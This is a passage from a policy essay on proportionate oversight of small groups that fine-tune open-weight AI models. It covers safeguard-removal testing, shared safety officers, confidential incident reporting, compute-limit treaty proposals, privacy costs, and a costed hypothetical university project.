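*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on November 18 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the regulation of AI. One is the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release, which the report treats separately from the need for safety evidence before release. The distinction makes sense because a company that can't correct or withdraw a model later needs more confidence that it is safe before releasing it. The report's summary links open-weight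 models to "new concerns of different uncontrolled harms".

For the same reason, Toh and Jain would require developers to test whether a model's safeguards survive attempts to remove them. An ordinary evaluation reveals little about how a model will behave after other people modify it. Such a rule would mainly affect the large developers that supply small groups, and they can afford the tests. It would work only in countries that adopted it, and many of the best open-weight models come from China.

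### Shared testing and safety staff

A government institute or a group of universities could test models for developers that can't afford their own specialists. Some of the tools are already free, such as Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software for running evaluations. The bigger problem for a small group is knowing which tests matter and how to interpret the results.

One safety officer could serve many groups. If 20 laboratories shared a post that cost $150,000 a year, each would pay $7,500. Small institutions already buy biosafety services in a similar way. Unlike the volunteers who ran DIYbio.org's advice service, a paid officer could visit each laboratory and would still be in the job the following year.

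A voluntary safety-testing service would help most with honest mistakes, since someone who wanted to do harm wouldn't ask for a safety check. Even well-meaning groups might stay away if they feared that the tester would leak their ideas or ban their release. The service could promise confidentiality unless it found an immediate danger, and funders could pay for groups to use it. It would also need good security, because it would hold other people's most worrying models.

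### Incident reporting without a size limit

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require incident reporting starting at 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as the state laws. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the act would place heavier duties on developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Penalties on that scale would be absurd for a student project, but a small group could reasonably send a short report when its agent broke into another system or a user found a dangerous skill in its model.

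American aviation offers a better design than the bill. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from both airline crews and private pilots. NASA removes the names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI version could protect groups that reported promptly, while keeping penalties for those that hid serious harm.

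Reports would reveal some problems that nobody sees now, such as several start-ups having the same trouble with one open-weight model, but much would still go unreported. A group that publishes weights usually doesn't know what strangers do with them, and many small developers would never have heard of the scheme. Canada has a list of licensed laboratories and can remind each one to report exposures, but no country has such a list of people who modify AI models. A hosting site could partly make up for this by putting a reporting link on every model's page.

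### Stronger public defences

Defences can work even if no one finds the group responsible. A browser maker that fixes a flaw quickly protects users from both criminal gangs and careless students. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period when defenders may have an advantage, and calls for work on insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. Anthropic (2026) proposes public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out.

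Copying helps software defenders, because a company can send a patch to millions of machines almost as easily as an attacker can share a model. But attackers can study a published patch and attack machines that don't have it yet, as the Firefox experiment showed. Hospitals and small businesses are often slow to install patches, and some devices never receive them.

Biological defences take much longer. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, divide them into measures to delay, detect, withstand and combat an attack. For example, DNA screening can delay an attacker, and testing sewage can reveal a new disease. Scharfman and Strahle warn that AI may improve much faster than anyone can build this physical infrastructure. The comparison with biosafety favours spending on defence here, because vaccines, clean indoor air and disease surveillance work whether a pathogen comes from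 an AI design, a laboratory accident or nature. The main objection is their cost, and governments tend to cut such spending when there is no outbreak.

### Much lower computing limits

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction want much tighter control of computing. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system that could halt large training runs, using chip registries, customer checks and hardware that stops at a set number of operations. They prefer to trigger a halt based on compute rather than capability tests because tests can miss unknown dangers, but they would use broad capability tests to decide when to lower the compute limit as algorithms improve.

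A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 sets even lower thresholds. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22 FLOP, and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, had suggested a limit of eight top-end chips in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

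No country has adopted anything close to this. A 16-chip limit would bring university departments, hospitals and ordinary companies under international inspection. Rival governments would have to trust each other's inspectors, and most policymakers don't think the danger is certain or close enough to justify such a limit.

Even these limits would miss much of what small groups do. The s1-32B team used exactly 16 H100s for about 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. MIRI's supporters could rightly reply that if nobody trains stronger models, small groups will have nothing stronger to fine-tune. But that doesn't help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and the hacking experiments used models of that kind.

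### Costs to research, competition and privacy

Independent researchers often do what new rules would discourage. They test safeguards by trying to remove them, and they may have to train a model to use a dangerous skill in order to measure it. University College London or a three-person nonprofit can do this without worrying about a product's sales, and their findings sometimes embarrass the company that made the model. Toh and Jain propose guaranteeing auditors and outside testers access to restricted models. This would help only if companies couldn't choose who those auditors and testers are.

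Ball argues in a draft federal law that a patchwork of state and local rules places an undue burden on start-ups and open-source communities. Like Sacks's objection to a lower compute threshold, this argument is that fixed costs favour large companies. Free testing, one national form and exemptions for harmless work would reduce this advantage, while a licence for every model would increase it and could leave the public more dependent on a few companies. Open weights let people run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages and check them independently. Toh and Jain count these as benefits to weigh against any restriction.

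Customer checks also create records of who is doing what research. A government could use these records to watch journalists or political opponents, and thieves could steal them. Providers could keep only names and total chip-hours, delete them after a fixed period and require a court order before sharing them, but some privacy would still be lost, as it is with bank records. That loss is harder to justify for a customer who rents one chip for an afternoon than for one who rents thousands.

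Critics can also object that malicious groups will ignore all these measures. This is largely true of someone working at home with downloaded weights. But a rule can be useful if it prevents accidents among people who follow it, and there isn't yet good evidence on how many harmful groups are careless and how many are malicious. Measures that rely on cooperation are therefore easiest to defend when they require little money or effort.

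### One university project under a proportionate scheme

Suppose a university laboratory has a $150,000 grant to fine-tune an open-weight model to find and repair flaws in hospital software. The same skill could help someone attack a hospital. The scheme below is hypothetical, as are all its hours, prices and test results. Laboratory time costs $60 an hour and a specialist's time $100 an hour.

The researchers first fill in a one-page form with their grant application, stating which model they will start from, whether the work could improve a dangerous capability, and whether they plan to release the weights. Most AI projects at the university would need no other review. This one goes to a shared safety officer, who lets it proceed on condition that the team keeps the weights on a university server until after testing. The cloud provider has already verified the university's account, so the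 team can rent chips without further checks.

After training, the team and a shared testing service give the model a short set of hacking tasks. It solves 40% of them, compared with 22% for the original model and 30% for the best similar model that anyone can download. Since the new model has more hacking ability than attackers could already get, the service runs a fuller test, which confirms the result. The team publishes its paper and its repairs immediately but lets only verified hospital security staff and researchers use the model, through a website that the testing service runs. Some months later, a user shares a password, and the team reports the incident.

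| Stage | Laboratory hours | Specialist hours | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening form | 2 | 0 | $0 |
| Safety officer's review | 6 | 6 | $0 |
| Short test | 8 | 12 | $500 |
| Full test | 20 | 40 | $2,000 |
| Controlled access for a year | 10 | 20 | $1,500 |
| Incident report | 2 | 2 | $0 |
| **Total** | **48** | **80** | **$4,000** |

The total is $14,880, about a tenth of the grant. If the laboratory had to pay this itself, it might drop the project or describe it less candidly on the form, so the funder should cover the cost separately. Most projects would cost far less to oversee. If the university had 200 AI projects a year, of which 20 needed a review and four went through every stage, the scheme would cost about $98,000, or $492 per project.

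The same researchers could do the work in their spare time, on their own chips, with weights they had already downloaded. No funder, safety officer or cloud provider would then be involved, and the first outsiders able to ask about testing would be the operators of the site where the researchers uploaded the finished model.
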